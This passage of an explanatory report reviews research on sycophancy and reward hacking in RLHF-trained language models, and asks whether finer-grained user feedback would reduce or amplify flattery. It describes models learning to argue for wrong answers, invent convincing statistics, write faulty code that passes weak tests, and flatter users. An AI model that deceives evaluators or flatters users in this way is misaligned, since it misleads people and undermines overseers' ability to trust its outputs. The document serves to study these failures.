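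| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of careful judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, model of votes by chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. They learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence, such as statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple checks the students wrote. The evaluators used the full three minutes for the arguments and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it, so they weren't lazy.

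When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding answers for looking right, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small even for 2024, and people with more time or expertise might have caught more errors. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they may be harder to spot.

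### How much sycophancy comes from people's approval?

If people rewarded agreement everywhere, the answers they prefer would be much more agreeable than those they reject. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three large collections of human choices. An AI grader rated how far each response supported the user's claim and judged whether the claim was valid. In tests, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92 percent of the time.

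| Who chose | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers acting as users (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Real users (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was appropriate because the user was right. The last column is more worrying. It covers mistaken moral claims and subtracts the "less agreeable" share from the "more agreeable" share. The real users, who most resemble a live audience, rewarded unjustified support the most, while the annotators slightly penalized it. The requests and responses also differed between the collections, so the difference may not be entirely due to who gave the feedback.

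Much sycophancy appears before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. Once the models had learned from example answers, they already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But many developers of open models now use AI judges to supply the preferences, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs ratings from real users.

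*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separated two kinds of sycophancy. Models deferred to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", even before they were trained as assistants. But at that stage they mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, and they began to give in only after assistant training.

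The two studies seem to conflict over the open model Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues found it gave up correct answers less often after training as an assistant (46 percent, down from 59), while Yao and colleagues found it did so more often. The first study used rebuttals with increasingly elaborate arguments, and the second used a bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues also compared answers the models held with equal confidence. This matters because later training makes models more confident, so a model can change its answer less often even if it gives the user's opinion just as much weight.

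No single figure can therefore describe how common sycophancy is. The finished models that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned correct answers 43 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model, and sided with users' stated opinions more than 90 percent of the time. These models are small, and the strongest commercial systems may behave differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot that remembers its users may thus become more sycophantic without further training.

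The remedies depend on the cause. Jerry Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy in 2023 by training models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Yang and colleagues recommend checking the data from every stage of training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and balancing preference data so that it doesn't reward agreement where correction is needed. Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't solve the problem by itself. In one experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a small model trained with judges instructed to emphasize values such as empathy and supportiveness agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained with judges instructed to play those values down.

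A developer can also overcorrect by training a model never to yield. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that a model should still be able to change its mind for good reasons. If a tenant correctly points out that a deadline is thirty days, not ninety, a model trained never to yield would repeat its error.

### Would finer feedback help or make things worse?

Suppose a tenant complains about a landlord, and an AI system replies, "You're right to be furious. You have ninety days to dispute the deduction. You clearly know your rights." The deadline is wrong, but the tenant enjoys the answer and gives it a thumbs-up, which rewards the false deadline along with the two compliments.

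An informed rater who could mark each sentence would label the compliments as flattery and the deadline as false, and the developer could then penalize each fault separately. Wu and colleagues' experiment with sentence-by-sentence penalties for toxic language supports this approach. Feedback about a specific fault has also helped in practice. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers and additional labeled comparisons to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

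If the tenant does the marking, the feedback could have a worse effect than a single thumbs-up. The tenant might press green for both compliments and not react to the deadline. If the presses were added up, each extra compliment could earn the system another point, whereas a thumbs-up is worth the same however many compliments the answer contains. Averaging the presses would remove the incentive to add more sentences, but the system could still gain by replacing a dull caveat with praise. Meta's chatbot learned to overuse "bye" from hearts attached to whole messages, and would presumably have learned it faster from presses tied to the exact phrase. The same efficiency that helped Wu and colleagues reduce toxic language would help a system learn to flatter.

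Finer marks also don't help if the rater can't see the fault. The evaluators who believed invented statistics might have highlighted them as the best part of the argument. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether more detailed feedback would make people harder to mislead, but they didn't do so. Nobody seems to have compared how much a system flatters users when it is trained on their likes for individual phrases with how much it does when trained on the same users' likes for whole answers.

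The existing results suggest that what people are asked to mark matters more than how finely they mark it. Labels for defined faults can reduce flattery if the people labeling can recognize those faults. Users' likes are safer for choosing which passages a person should inspect than for training a model directly. If many tenants press green at "You clearly know your rights", training on those presses would make the model produce the sentence more often, whereas a developer could check whether it helps tenants and remove it if it doesn't.
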